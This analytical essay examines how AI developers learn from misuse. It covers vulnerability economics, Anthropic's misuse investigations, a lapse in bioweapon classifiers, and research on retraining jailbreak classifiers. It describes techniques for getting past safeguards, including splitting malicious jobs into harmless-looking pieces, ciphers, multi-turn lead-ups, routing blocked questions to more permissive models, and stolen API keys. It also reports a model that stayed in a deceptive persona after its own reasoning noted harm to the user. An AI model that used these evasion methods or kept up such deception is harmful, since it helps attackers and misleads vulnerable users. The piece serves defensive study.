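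The result doesn't help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, because it concerns an average over many attacks. Early attacks that the defender hasn't yet learned to stop barely affect that average, but with these weapons the first attack could be the disaster. Barth and colleagues say that reactive defence is unsuited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender gets no next round in which to apply what it learned. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) also rejects waiting to see whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong safeguards should be. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, told reporters that detection would have to be nearly perfect and that 99% would not be enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

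Some cases fall between these extremes, such as an AI-assisted intrusion that shuts down a hospital. The developer would survive and could learn from the attack, but some patients might die.

### A million flaws

Each step in the graph stands for many weaknesses, and spending money to secure a step makes all of its weaknesses costlier to exploit. Anderson instead counted each weakness separately.

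*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* starts from how ordinary testing makes programs more dependable. Testers find the most obvious flaws first. A flaw that causes a failure every ten minutes will be found within an hour, but one that causes a failure once in ten thousand hours will probably survive a thousand hours of testing. After t hours of testing, most of the remaining flaws cause failures less than once in t hours.

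Let r be the rate at which a flaw shows up, so that the chance of nobody having found it after t hours is e^(−rt). Anderson, building on earlier work with Brady and Ball, argues that in well-tested code the number of flaws with a rate near r is roughly proportional to 1/r. This means that flaws appearing once in 100 to 1,000 hours were originally about as numerous as flaws appearing once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Adding up the failures from all of them gives

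failure rate = ∫ r · (K/r) · e^(−rt) dr ≈ K/t

where K is larger for code that was worse to begin with. To halve the failure rate, testers have to double all the testing they have ever done. Anderson thought this fitted Rescorla's finding that patching barely reduced the supply of flaws.

An attacker gains from this slow progress because he needs only one flaw. Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* with Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian, whose job is to stop him. The computer runs a product with a million flaws, each taking a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy has a day job, so he can search for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year.

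In a year, Paddy can expect to find one flaw (1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000). Brian has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw in that time, so he removes about 10,000 of them and has a 99% chance of missing Paddy's. (Anderson's text says Brian finds 100,000 flaws, or 10%, which is ten times the number Anderson's own figures give.) Brian would need about 690 million hours, or 69 years at his current rate, to have an even chance of removing Paddy's flaw.

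If Brian catches Paddy and repairs the flaw Paddy used, 999,999 flaws remain, and Paddy will probably find a new one in another thousand hours. In this setting, the defender learns almost nothing of lasting value from an attack.

Anderson did think attackers search better than hired testers. He mentions students in Germany who lost legal access to the Sky channel showing *Star Trek* in the early 1990s and worked hard to break its encryption. But even if each of Paddy's hours were worth ten of Brian's, and Brian saw everything Paddy found, Brian would gain the equivalent of only 10,000 hours on top of his ten million. He would need to watch many attackers closely for their work to make much difference.

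The example is deliberately extreme because all million flaws are equally obscure, so Brian has no easy ones to fix. He would do far better under the K/t pattern. If K were 10, for example, ten million hours of testing would leave a failure rate of one per million hours, and Paddy would need a thousand years to find a flaw. The size of the defender's disadvantage therefore depends on how many obscure flaws there are, which nobody can count in advance.

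### One repair for many flaws

Anderson saw a few ways out of Brian's predicament. Perhaps only 1% of the flaws matter for security, in which case Paddy needs 100,000 hours, or a hundred volunteers, to find one. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to find all its flaws, though he doubted software companies would, since it would make work harder for the developers who write applications for their products.

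Or a single change might remove many flaws at once. If half of them are buffer overflows of one kind, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) might remove all 500,000, which would take Brian 69 years one by one. But Paddy's search would only double, from 1,000 hours to 2,000, because he can use any of the remaining flaws. Brian would have to remove 99% of the flaws to make Paddy search for 100,000 hours.

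Much of the disagreement between Anderson and Barth and colleagues disappears because spending on a step in the graph works like the new compiler. It affects every attack that uses that step, including untried attacks. The reactive model is a reasonable guide if developers can respond to a jailbreak by making a whole family of jailbreaks harder. If they can only block the one prompt they saw, they are in Brian's position.

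Attackers can learn from families of flaws too. The specialised processors that protect PINs in cash machines had existed for about twenty years and had attracted little attention outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson writes that the technology became largely ineffective.

### When AI makes searching cheap

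Anderson's equivalence result, first set out in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, was about whether publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders, but it applies equally to a tool that speeds up everyone's search. Suppose AI makes searching a hundred times faster. The defender's t hours now do the work of 100t, so the failure rate per hour of searching at the old speed drops to K/(100t). But the attacker also does a hundred old hours' worth of searching in each hour, so his success rate returns to K/t, the same as before.

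They cancel only if there are always rarer flaws left to find. In the example of Paddy and Brian, the number of flaws is finite, so speeding up both of them has a different effect. The table assumes that Brian searches for a year and repairs everything he finds before Paddy begins his 1,000 hours.

| Speed-up for both | Flaws left after Brian's year | Flaws Paddy can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
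| none | 990,000 | 1 |
| 10 times | 905,000 | 9 |
| 100 times | 368,000 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 0.05 |

At first, faster searching by both sides helps Paddy, because Brian still misses most of the flaws. Once Brian searches thoroughly enough to exhaust the supply, Paddy's chances collapse. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this kind of scaling in 2019, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that it helps only organisations that invest in defence. If Paddy alone became a thousand times faster, he would find about 990 flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. When AI quadrupled the arrival of vulnerabilities and the rate of attacks while defensive resources stayed the same, the expected number of open vulnerabilities rose substantially.

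Firefox's developers believe they are approaching the bottom of that table. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in one release, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla argues that the "defects are finite" and that cheap discovery takes away the advantage attackers had from flaws that only months of expensive human work could uncover.

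The numbers aren't enough to settle that. If harder flaws kept turning up, we would also expect a stronger model to find many more after a weaker one had checked the program. The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more encouraging. Its developers had already scanned the code with several AI tools, and *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that Mythos found one more vulnerability.

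Mozilla's reasoning also depends on Firefox being built in modules that people can understand. Mozilla warns that AI-written code might lose this property, and language models don't have it. Nobody can inspect a model's billions of numerical parameters and list every jailbreak, so even if the number of jailbreaks is finite, that may not help a defender.

Another weakness of Anderson's calculation is that it assumes the searches are independent. Paddy is safe because Brian's testers are unlikely to find the same flaw. With AI tools, people increasingly find the same flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who receives reports on the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Tarreau said that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct, and that different people now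 sent duplicate reports of the same bug daily, which had never happened before. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as already public, because others tend to find it at the same time, often on the same day.

If attackers use the same tools as defenders, a developer who runs them first will remove many of the flaws the attackers would have found. This overlap weakens Rescorla's case against hunting for flaws, which relied on criminals rarely finding the same ones. But it also means attackers are more likely than before to find a flaw that a developer has found and not yet repaired, so developers have less time to repair it.

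### Repairs that lag behind

Anderson's equivalence also assumes that developers fix flaws as soon as they find them. He knew that they often don't. According to a study he cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. AI makes this delay matter more because it speeds up finding flaws more than verifying and patching them. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) describes a forecast of about 66,000 published software vulnerabilities that year, more than analysts could verify and patch, though the share that needed urgent action had held steady. Even duplicate reports take up maintainers' time. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, called the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated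 vulnerability reports*.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this with a number of interested attackers per flaw that grows over time. The expected total of exploits stays finite only if that growth is slower than both the discovery of flaws and the effective rate of patching, so a defender who greatly improves one but neglects the other still falls behind. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the same contest as a race in which the defender has more stages to complete than the attacker, who only needs a working exploit. The defender has to test a patch, ship it and wait for people to install it.

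Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when this kind of feedback is enough to protect an AI system. They show that a defender facing a finite number of possible attacks will eventually have stopped all of them if every remaining attack keeps some chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates don't undo earlier protection. The last condition is hard to meet for companies that replace their models every few months. Majumdar and Chavan also consider systems whose attack surface keeps growing. In those systems, a defender may eventually stop any particular attack without ever having stopped all of them at any one time.

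## What developers see of misuse, and what they miss

The reactive defender in Barth and colleagues' model observes every attack, but an AI developer sees only the requests that pass through its own service. It has to pick out the harmful ones from a huge number of ordinary conversations. It misses some attackers, and when it catches one, it often learns more about its customers than about its AI model.

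### From the first signal to the ban

At Anthropic, a case can begin with an automated alert, the company's enforcement staff, a partner organisation or something published elsewhere. In May 2026 the company's classifier for biological misuse blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which can cause weeks of fever and severe pain, in ways that might help it spread and evade the immune system. Investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

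Automated checks are less likely to catch someone like the Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who had Claude write slanted news for a local radio station. Most of his output looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic found the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

Investigators then try to work out what the user was doing. With propaganda, a developer can watch people plan and write before anything appears on social media, but it can't see what happens after they publish. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency through their shared hosting. It had to rely on outside data to find out whether anyone read the sites, and that data suggested few people did.

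The next step is to identify who is behind an account, because a ban does little to stop people who can open another. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

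The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of progress. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for policy violations of all kinds. Users filed 398,000 appeals and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. In the previous half-year it reversed only 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or about one in thirty. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, reviewed appeals more generously, or heard from more of the people it had wrongly banned. Whatever the reason, tens of thousands of customers temporarily lost access because of a false positive.

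Bans can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covered roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform ran on the agency's own computers and kept working.

Developers can still change their safeguards and warn others. After a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, for instance, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of attack, according to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

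### The 832 accounts

Individual cases can't show whether misuse is becoming more serious. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for a trend in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, from scouting a target to stealing or destroying its data. This gave them 13,873 observed actions.

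About two thirds of the users asked for help developing malware. Far fewer used Claude inside a network they had already broken into. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer in a victim's network to another.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Guru and colleagues added these components instead of multiplying them, which would have given a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, not the chance that an attack succeeds.

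The share of the accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this mainly as a change in what attackers ask for. Requests to list the user accounts on a system, which usually come from attackers already inside it, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. The development of malware and other tools fell by 12%.

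They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose Anthropic at first caught mostly users who asked outright for malware, and later got better at recognising people who worked quietly inside networks. The share of high-risk accounts would rise even if attackers hadn't changed.

The team's choice of accounts could have a similar effect, because the team included only those whose activity it could describe in enough detail. If investigators learned to reconstruct more of what each user did, they would have found more damage in the later cases and scored them higher. The number of techniques counts against this explanation, because the median account used 16 in both halves of the year, and that number would probably have risen if investigators had been seeing more of each case. The steady median doesn't rule out that they were catching different people.

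Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their sample can't establish that, because it covers only some of the accounts that one company banned, and nobody knows how many others the company missed.

The study is more useful for understanding the worst case. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers built software around Claude that let it carry out most stages of an intrusion with little human help. That campaign scored the maximum of 100 in the study, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so a detector that counted techniques would not have singled it out.

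Anthropic says it has since updated its classifiers and other detectors to look for the techniques associated with high scores, and is developing ways to recognise long chains of autonomous actions. This is a plausible example of learning from abuse. A red team could have built similar software, but that wouldn't have shown which methods real attackers were using.

Guru and colleagues also list changes that are less closely connected to the 832 accounts. Anthropic now blocks requests for ransomware and mass data theft in real time on its most capable models, and security professionals can apply for wider access. Anthropic also studied the hacking abilities of its strongest model before considering a general release, which a developer would have good reason to do even if it had never banned an attacker. Guru and colleagues don't report whether attacks became less frequent or less successful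 after any of these changes.

### Ordinary work for dishonest customers

The fake dating apps in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how misuse can succeed without a jailbreak. A studio based in China ran more than 20 of them. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas played by Claude, which chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio advertised its service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. It also paid real people to appear in the same feed, about one for every three AI personas, so that someone could make a live video call if a user wanted proof.

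Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Flirting in character is harmless enough if customers know they are talking to a machine. The studio's lie was in its advertising, and nobody could detect it by reading a single conversation. A model that resisted every jailbreak might have written the same messages.

The model did have a weakness, though, because in a few of the sampled conversations it stayed in character even after its written reasoning mentioned the harm to the user. In some of these, the user had already mentioned a serious illness or acute distress. A developer could train a model to break character at such moments, which would help some victims but would not stop the business.

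Anthropic had to identify the customer to stop the business itself. The studio reached Claude through resellers and many throwaway accounts, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse. Anthropic also passed details to Apple and Google, whose app reviewers the studio had tried to deceive, and to the other AI companies whose models the studio used.

Anthropic had faced a similar problem the year before. North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Western technology companies, and the regime used their salaries to fund its weapons programmes. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity on Claude, and general programming made up another 26%. Any employed programmer might ask for the same help. Anthropic discovered many of the accounts through public reporting and then found more with information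 from partners.

Other cases do expose a fault in the safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware. When he split the work into small, harmless-looking jobs across several sessions, the safeguards worked less consistently. A developer can respond by judging related requests together, which would make the system more robust against others who try the same trick.

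Some cases mix mundane requests with ones a model could refuse. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers for the Russian government and defence industry. Most of his requests were for things like price enquiries and tender documents, but he also had it write briefings for his director that openly described how to get around European export controls.

When Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after a case, it can therefore mean quite different things. For example, if it gets better at recognising throwaway accounts, the next dating studio will have to spend more on accounts that pass. This hardening may protect a lot of people, but it doesn't make the model more robust, and it does nothing against a fraudster who signs up as an ordinary customer.

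What developers learn from fraud may not improve the filters that get the most attention. When Anthropic published the scope of the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, it excluded fraud and scams, including social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or information) that involves no malware or other cyber element. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics, though the company doesn't specify which. The exclusion makes sense because romance scam messages contain little that a ransomware filter could detect, but for the same reason, a year of those scams would do little to improve the filter.

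Biology poses the same difficulty. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins. Its classifier rarely intervened, by design, because it targets known weapons and this work could lead to new painkillers as well as new poisons. The company concluded from this use that no classifier can reliably identify such a user's intent, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to people it has vetted.

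### Someone else's key

Checks on customers fail when the attacker uses a real customer's account. Companies that build products on a model identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that their software sends with every request. Anyone who has the key can also send requests, and the owner is billed for them.

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and related organisations, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a program to find keys that owners had left in public software packages, then switched between several keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, used one victim's key for about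 three weeks to attack other organisations. Other thieves have hijacked companies' AI agents to make them reveal their keys.

In these cases, the developer sees an existing customer using the system more. The developer may have verified that customer's identity thoroughly, and the verification is still correct. Banning the account cuts off the customer as well as the thief.

Resellers cause the opposite confusion by hiding many users behind one account. One relay that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" and stole its customers' login details. It secretly sent their requests to a different model, so Anthropic never received them.

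Stolen accounts and keys are easier to spot when investigators can compare requests over time. Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a document on the company's risks. Anthropic gives this as one reason for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

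Many honest customers would object to that, because they chose a service that stores nothing in order to protect confidential material. But the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Developers can learn more from misuse if they keep more data, but everyone whose data they keep loses some privacy.

Even with complete records, a developer sees only its own share of the work when an attacker divides a job among several companies' models.

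### Where blocked users go

A developer cannot patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and has no records of how they use it. The developer receives no alert when someone misuses the model and has no account to ban, so it may hear about an attack only from a victim or the police.

Users can also switch to another model when a developer blocks them. After Anthropic began refusing requests from the chikungunya platform, the operator changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described the project as a remedy for excessive refusals. As a result, Anthropic would have received fewer dangerous requests from the platform while the research continued.

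Moving people to another model does sometimes reduce the harm. A researcher outside the United States wanted help with experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this type of work, so the researcher spent several weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mostly clerical help and that a stronger model would have helped much more.

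How much a filter reduces misuse overall depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose 100 fraudsters use one company's model and a new filter stops 80 of them. Twenty give up, and 60 switch to a rival's model, where half of them succeed. The company would record an 80% fall in fraud, but 50 of the 100 would still be committing fraud, 20 with its model and 30 with the rival's.

The real figure may be worse for fraud, because writing a convincing message doesn't require a leading model. The dating studio was already using another company's small model to suggest replies for its human workers. Losing Claude would have been inconvenient, but the studio could probably have continued with a cheaper model. Pandemic research and sophisticated hacking depend more on a model's ability, so a filter on the strongest models can achieve more there, at least until other models catch up.

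Some of the catching up is itself misuse. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This is normal when the stronger model's owner agrees, but Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to distil Claude without permission. OpenAI and Google have also reported attempts to distil their models. In the same week that Anthropic published its findings, US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of doing this systematically, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

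One of the seven, Zhipu, wanted to collect answers to hacking challenges before it released a new model, GLM 5.3. Its staff first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to another American company's leading model and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 because they judged both to have weaker safeguards.

In one writer's opinion on ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, which is freely available, is as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If that is even roughly right, an attacker whom Anthropic turns away doesn't lose much. The refusals Anthropic has trained into Claude also don't carry over when another company copies Claude's abilities.

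### Eleven months without a filter

Developers can also miss misuse through their own mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been missing for eleven months from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had hired and vetted them, and Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

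The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything on these platforms and stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Without those records, the lack of blocking was much harder to notice. If a contractor had asked for help with a pathogen, no alert would have reached a reviewer.

The gap opened in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, and lasted until April 2026. When the company published a risk report in February, it did not know about the gap and had not considered the contractor platforms a possible source of risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company discovered the gap some time after the report.

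Nothing suggests that misuse revealed the missing filters. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the stored conversations for dangerous biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and harmless purposes.

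That is somewhat reassuring, but people read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they would have missed anything it didn't flag. Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were short, whereas someone building a weapon would need help over weeks.

A separate incident on the same platforms did involve misuse. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models without permission. For about two weeks they were able to use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers to block their requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. The tip was about the stolen key, not the missing classifiers. Both problems ended in the same month, so staff may have found one while investigating the other, but even then they relied on an outsider's tip.

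Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that this is the right thing to worry about. He adds that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route with no classifiers, rather than a jailbreak. A developer that assumed the cause was a jailbreak might then spend months improving a classifier that had never processed the request.

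Waiting for abuse to reveal such a gap is a poor strategy when the setting that creates the gap also turns off the alerts. A much simpler check would have been to take one request the classifier should block and send it through every route people use to reach the model. That test would have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms on the first day.

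## From an observed attack to a stronger filter

A developer that has caught a jailbreak can retrain either the model or the safety classifier that guards it. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the newest jailbreaks. A classifier is much smaller and can be retrained in under an hour. But if it learns to recognise only the prompt that got through, the developer is no better off than Brian in Anderson's example. The repair is much more useful if it also stops prompts that nobody has sent yet.

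### From one jailbreak to a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for turning an observed attack into a stronger filter. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain identity theft by asking for a scene in a thriller. The developer has to notice that the answer was harmful and save the prompt. A second language model then summarises the trick and applies it to many other forbidden requests, such as asking for thriller scenes about forging passports or breaking into a bank's network. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation.

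A classifier trained only on these variants might learn to block any request involving a thriller. The developer therefore adds about as many harmless requests and fine-tunes the classifier, or continues its training, on both. The retrained classifier scores how likely each incoming request is to be a jailbreak, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests from people such as novelists. The developer then tests the new classifier on attacks and harmless requests it hasn't seen, and installs it wherever people use the model.

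Peng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, using six published attack strategies. One strategy has an AI rewrite a refused request until the target model answers, and another hides the request inside a routine task such as finishing a computer program. The other four are asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing, filling the prompt with examples of a model complying, leading up to the request over several messages, and writing the request in a cipher. In the hardest test, the defence had only one successful example of each strategy, from which the second model tried to produce 1,000 variants.

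The team then attacked again with different harmful requests, using both the original strategies and altered versions of them. For example, a defence that had been shown requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, was tested on requests in Morse code. Retraining the classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered ones.

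The team set the threshold so that the system would refuse about as many requests as before. Otherwise, the classifier could have stopped more attacks simply by blocking more requests of every kind. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, but Peng and colleagues think this was partly because the classifier was trained on the same collection of ordinary conversations that they used to test it.

They compared retraining with four other ways of using the same variants:

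- A language model wrote text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks, much like the rules in an old spam filter.
- A simple statistical classifier compared numerical summaries of the prompts.
- The original classifier stayed as it was but received the five most similar known attacks along with each request.
- The system added a reminder to the user's prompt, worded to neutralise the jailbreak.

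From a single example, the text patterns achieved a reduction of more than 15-fold on the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. One would expect this from a defence that looks for particular wording, and OpenAI ran into the same weakness when it patched one "DAN" prompt after another.

Most of the gain from retraining depended on the variants. When the team trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, repeated to fill the training set, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across both kinds of test. With the full set of variants, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less, though training on the strongest model's variants left about 40% fewer successful attacks than training on the weakest's. Some variants didn't contain the harmful request they were meant to. One that was supposed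 to ask how to build a bomb asked how to build an emergency warning device from household items, and the method would still have labelled it an attack.

These results are good evidence that a developer can learn far more from a jailbreak than how to block that one prompt. But the defence had seen an example of every strategy it faced, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it would handle a new one. The experiment also assumed that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and nobody designed the altered attacks to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues recommend the method mainly for misuse in which a single failure does little damage. Barth and colleagues exclude catastrophic attacks from their model for much the same reason.

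### What Anthropic learned from bounty hunters

Anthropic adopted the method within months. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the method among the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released with classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic planned to strengthen those classifiers within days to weeks of finding a jailbreak, depending on the threat.

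Anthropic first tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier version of the classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variants. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, according to the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). This test was more realistic than the original experiment because people wrote the attacks and could change their approach over time. However, they were responding to the earlier version, so their attacks were not adapted to the new classifier.

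The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one to two hours to evaluate, but installing it could take days. It also blocked harmless questions about advanced biology somewhat more often. Anthropic expected to need weeks or months to develop a new kind of defence against attacks that exposed a more fundamental weakness.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that jailbreaks of the biological classifiers "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", but not how long. The company had fixed all but the most recent one. It knew of no universal jailbreak for these classifiers that had become public since May 2025, although it had expected one to be available on up to 10–20% of days.

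All the jailbreaks in that account came from outside testers and from a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month took part. They use special accounts that let the company watch and train on their attempts. Anthropic gave lower priority to offline monitoring, in which slower and more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that got through. The company had not found the results useful enough to act on.

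Offline monitoring is the most direct way for a developer to learn from criminals who have beaten its filter. If Anthropic got little out of it, the company has so far learned mostly from people it pays, even in the best-documented use of rapid response. Biological weapons may be unusual, because very few customers try to make them. A filter for hacking or fraud would face many more real attacks.

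Much of the protection also existed before anyone had attacked it. To build the first generation of these classifiers, Anthropic wrote down what Claude should and should not help with, and a language model used those rules to generate training examples. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The next improvement came from researchers who attacked the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how they found two classes of attack and then built a system that was harder to break.

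Retraining a classifier doesn't help on a route where it isn't running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" after discovering that it had left the filters off for its contractors.

### Keeping up with new jailbreaks

Rapid response repairs a filter after a particular jailbreak. A developer can also retrain the filter on a schedule, using the requests received since the last update. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this regular retraining makes over ten months in 2023.

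AI companies don't publish their customers' requests, so the team built a substitute dataset from 19,650 harmless requests and 3,900 jailbreaks. The harmless requests came from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the team drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring those that were popular or quickly becoming so, and attached a different harmful question to each. The dates of the jailbreaks therefore reflect what people were voting for, which only roughly indicates what attackers were using.

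A detector trained only on the first month got steadily worse, missing 0.2% of jailbreaks in its first weeks and 5.5% nine months later. The team then retrained it every week and compared the two versions at a threshold where each blocked one in a thousand harmless requests. Over the whole period, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks, while the retrained one missed 0.3%.

The updated detector needed no new human labels. Each week, it classified the latest requests, and the team retrained it as if all its answers had been right. This worked as well as giving it the correct answers, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognise most of the new ones. Repetition probably also helped, since the JailbreakChat samples contained only 76 different jailbreaks, each appearing about 40 times on average. For much of the year, the detector was classifying familiar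 prompts with new questions attached. Real attackers do reuse popular jailbreaks, but the result is weaker evidence of how well the detector would work against people who write their own.

When people had labelled only the first week of requests, the detector could no longer improve by training on its own labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it missed in that case, at a threshold where it blocked three in every thousand harmless requests.

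| Retraining | Missed, using its own labels | Missed, using correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

At a looser threshold, where the detector blocked 1% of harmless requests, retraining it on its own labels even made it slightly worse than not retraining it. Its early mistakes had become part of its training data. More traffic, including more abuse, doesn't help a detector that labels that traffic incorrectly.

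Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that looked nothing like the ones in the data. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer from the model, the updated detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. It could not have learned much from these attacks by retraining on its own labels, because it would have labeled most of them harmless.

For such cases the team built a second system, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others. If the model answers enough of those, the system concludes that the rest of the prompt is a jailbreak. This caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks. The system blocked too many harmless requests to be used for retraining the detector automatically, but Piet and colleagues suggest using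 it to find new jailbreaks for human analysts.

This second system is a good example of learning from abuse, because it can only identify a jailbreak that has already worked on someone's model. But it would learn just as much from a tester's jailbreak as from a criminal's. Criminal attacks add only the information that a jailbreak is in use.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, Anthropic had to retrain a classifier while US export controls kept its newest models off the market, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

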